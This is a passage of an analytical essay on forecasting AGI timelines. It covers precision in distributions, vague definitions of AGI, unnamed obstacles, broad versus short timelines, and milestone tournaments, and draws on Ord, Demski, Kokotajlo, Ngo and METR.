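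One contributor to the forum discussion *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* advises against giving distributions more precision than the reasons behind them justify. If a forecaster has no reason to choose between medians of 40 and 50, picking one adds nothing. By the same logic, someone who can't decide between weights of 50% and 80% should report a chance of 30% to 42%. Anyone setting a budget will eventually need a single number, but the range at least shows them that the disagreement is about the weight and not about compute.

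Forecasters can also combine whole forecasts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fits a probability distribution to the forecast in each of several technical reports and finds that Karnofsky's own estimate is consistent with them. This comparison is a good check on whether Karnofsky summarised the reports fairly, but it can't detect a mistake that the reports share.

### When the endpoint is vague

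Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades, as the surveys of researchers found. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting sites need criteria somebody can check, which usually means a narrower target than the general idea of AGI. Narrower targets are easier to meet, so the sites' dates are probably earlier. In early 2026 the median on Metaculus was about 2033, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey.

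Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley know what it means to be inside the cloud, but as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered it. So as AI improves, it becomes less clear what counts as AGI, even though uncertainty about how much compute is left to add may shrink. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* already argued that the best existing AI counted as AGI.

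Ord prefers to forecast AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology, because this endpoint matters for people's plans. It is also vague, but a precise definition can shift attention to the wrong thing. For example, a forecast of when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the hardest few per cent, some of which may be jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

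### Obstacles that nobody has named

Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive from a specific missing ability must know that nothing else is missing, but does not need to know how much compute AGI takes.

At a live discussion between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, an audience member called Mateusz raised this problem by comparing Demski to an optimist about AI safety. Pessimists often tell such optimists that, even with a good answer to every danger anyone has named, they should expect to die from one that nobody has thought of. Each time Benson-Tilsen pointed out a weakness of language models, Demski suggested how developers might fix it. Mateusz thought that after enough of these exchanges, Demski should also expect weaknesses that nobody had yet described.

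Demski answered that the first problem safety researchers miss in a superintelligent AI may kill everyone, whereas researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves. If AI becomes good enough at the particular skills that AI research needs, it can deal with its own remaining weaknesses.

Being able to retry is a good reason to expect eventual success, but it doesn't help much in predicting the date, because every failed attempt takes time. If each obstacle takes two years and researchers meet them one after another, three named obstacles take six years, and three more that nobody has named bring the total to twelve. Ord makes a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), saying that AI keeps going from poor to nearly perfect scores on benchmarks,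 but there may be one more layer of ability to master after the current one, or ten.

A forecaster can treat the number of obstacles as uncertain. At Demski's rate of one advance every two years, the chance of overcoming one obstacle within five years is 92%, and the chance of overcoming five is 11%. Someone who thinks there is either one obstacle or five, with equal probability, should give a 51% chance of overcoming them all in that time. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how many obstacles there are, though the 51% alone could be mistaken for ordinary uncertainty about timing.

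Demski's point about the mallet is stronger because it shortens the list. AI doesn't have to run a café to speed up AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it has already begun speeding it up. But the shorter list could also be incomplete. Ord doubts that current models have shown the rare creative ideas, or the judgement about which experiments to run, that further progress may require.

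A long list of obstacles can also make a forecast too late. Suppose AGI needs five new abilities and each has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. Multiplying the chances gives 17% (0.7⁵), which is correct only if the abilities arrive independently. If a single advance would bring all five, the chance is 70%. The real chance is probably between these two figures, because faster research or a better training method would help with all five abilities.

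The timing also depends on whether developers have to acquire the abilities in order. If each ability takes two years on average, acquiring five in sequence takes ten years on average. If five separate teams work on all five at once, one ability each, and each team succeeds at a random time, the last ability arrives after about 4.6 years on average.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, reasons from such a list. Its author finds it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 unless nearly all of these happen: several major breakthroughs come in quick succession, small improvements in training produce large jumps in long-range planning and similar skills, and algorithms keep improving extremely fast. The author grants, though, that AI's speed, its breadth of knowledge and its ability to try a problem a thousand times may make up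 for one or two gaps. An ability that AI can work around should be left out of the multiplication, because it is not really a requirement.

Ignoring other routes has the same effect. If three independent routes to AGI each have a 20% chance of succeeding by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% (1 − 0.8³). A forecaster who studies only the most promising route will estimate 20%, however carefully they study it. The opposite error, the subject of Hofstadter's law, is to picture one route in detail and forget what could go wrong along it.

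### Broad timelines and short ones

Ord thinks most people should respond to this doubt with a broad distribution. He argues that someone who is confident of a narrow range must believe that many equally well-informed people are wrong. The well-known forecasters also have wide distributions, although people usually quote only a single year from them.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He has since moved his forecast earlier. Ord divides the early 2026 distribution by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a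 65% chance of being unprepared.

According to *Broad Timelines*, every estimate in a 2023 Epoch AI summary had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval for transformative AI runs from about 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. He also suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. They put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, 20% and 6%, so an equal mixture gives about 25%.

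A broad forecast is hard to prove wrong, but it scores worse than a bolder forecast that turns out to be right. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A forecaster who said 60% will have assigned three times as much probability to the outcome as Ord if it arrives by then, and half as much if it doesn't. A broad forecast should also change in response to evidence such as METR's report on Anthropic, which came out after Ord published his distribution in March 2026 and repeated its median in July.

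Some people accept Ord's argument about probabilities but still think most work should assume short timelines. They reason that if AGI is close, fewer people have had time to prepare, the danger is probably greater, and plans made for today's companies and governments will still fit. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the impact a strategy would have if the scenario came true. If work is three times as effective in a scenario with a 25% chance as in the others, that scenario deserves as much weight as the other 75%. Forethought does not think short timelines obviously have this advantage.

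Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for early AGI, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk neglect longer projects. He estimates that the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or perhaps by half, which is a modest loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. He wants different people to prepare for different periods, so that nobody has to hedge against all of them. This dispute is about how to divide effort, and it gives forecasters no reason to change their probabilities. People who prepare for early AGI may come to think it more likely than their evidence supports.

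### Milestones fixed in advance

The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues also puts little trust in particular years. It rates the growth of compute, the growth of investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates as weak. Because AGI has not arrived, no forecast of it has ever come due, and nobody has systematically tried to replicate the main compute models or to break them. The review treats the agreement between methods as a reason for more confidence. It also warns that forecasters share social circles and incentives and can therefore make the same mistakes. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

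The review proposes building a track record through tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. One precedent is a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. AI's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions, and a panel of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Tournament results could be used to weight the forecasts in a mixture. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting AGI.

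Milestones can also combine the two methods. In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed a series of them in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. A one-minute AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have a minute for each. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and write short articles, a one-month AGI can supervise large projects, and a one-year AGI can do basically everything. Ngo thought existing systems had reached one second and were close to one minute.

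The ladder alone gives no dates. When a reader asked when AI would be able to pursue goals over several days, Ngo guessed that the length of time it could pursue them would grow tenfold every 18 months, which put that ability six or seven years away. His forecast combined litmus tests, which are the ladder's rungs, with an extrapolated growth rate. METR's doubling times of four to seven months mean a tenfold increase every 13 to 23 months, so Ngo's guess was a good one, although METR's standard, a 50% success rate on software tasks, is much lower than his.

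Another reader objected that length is a poor guide to difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but only the design work involves building up concepts that nobody has written down. If this is right, AI could move up Ngo's scale of task lengths quickly on some kinds of task and get stuck on others of the same length.

Ngo also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would probably review papers better than most peer reviewers and build and distribute whole apps by itself. He expected the best humans to remain better at following a plan over several days and at making scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. Humans lost their lead in theorem proving less than a year after his deadline.

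The essay on indicators goes further and describes a fast scenario and a slow one, with signs that would distinguish them. If AGI is only a few years away, many of the signs should show major progress in 2025, and nearly all of them should in 2026. Spending on data centres should keep growing geometrically, agents should work for hours in open-ended settings, and reasoning models should improve at tasks without clear right answers. Each year should also bring a breakthrough as important as reasoning models, preferably one that allows continual learning.

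By late 2026 spending had grown enormously and agents could handle long software tasks. But the fast scenario had not fully come true, because METR still found models weaker at work that requires judgement, and continual learning remained unsolved. The slow scenario fits no better, because it has AI only doubling the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs, while Cotra's calculation from METR's findings implies a considerably larger speed-up at Anthropic. Readers can see where each scenario went wrong because the signs to look for were recorded beforehand.

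Such a list would be more useful if the forecaster also wrote down how probable each sign is in each scenario. That would fix the likelihood ratios, and so how much each result would change the forecast, before anyone knows the results.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They advise against "trip wires" that trigger policies automatically, because the right response depends on unforeseeable circumstances. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. Their caution makes sense for a government, which may have to spend money or restrict an industry. A forecaster who commits in advance to changing a probability risks much less, and the commitment makes it harder for the forecaster to redefine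 the test after AI passes it.
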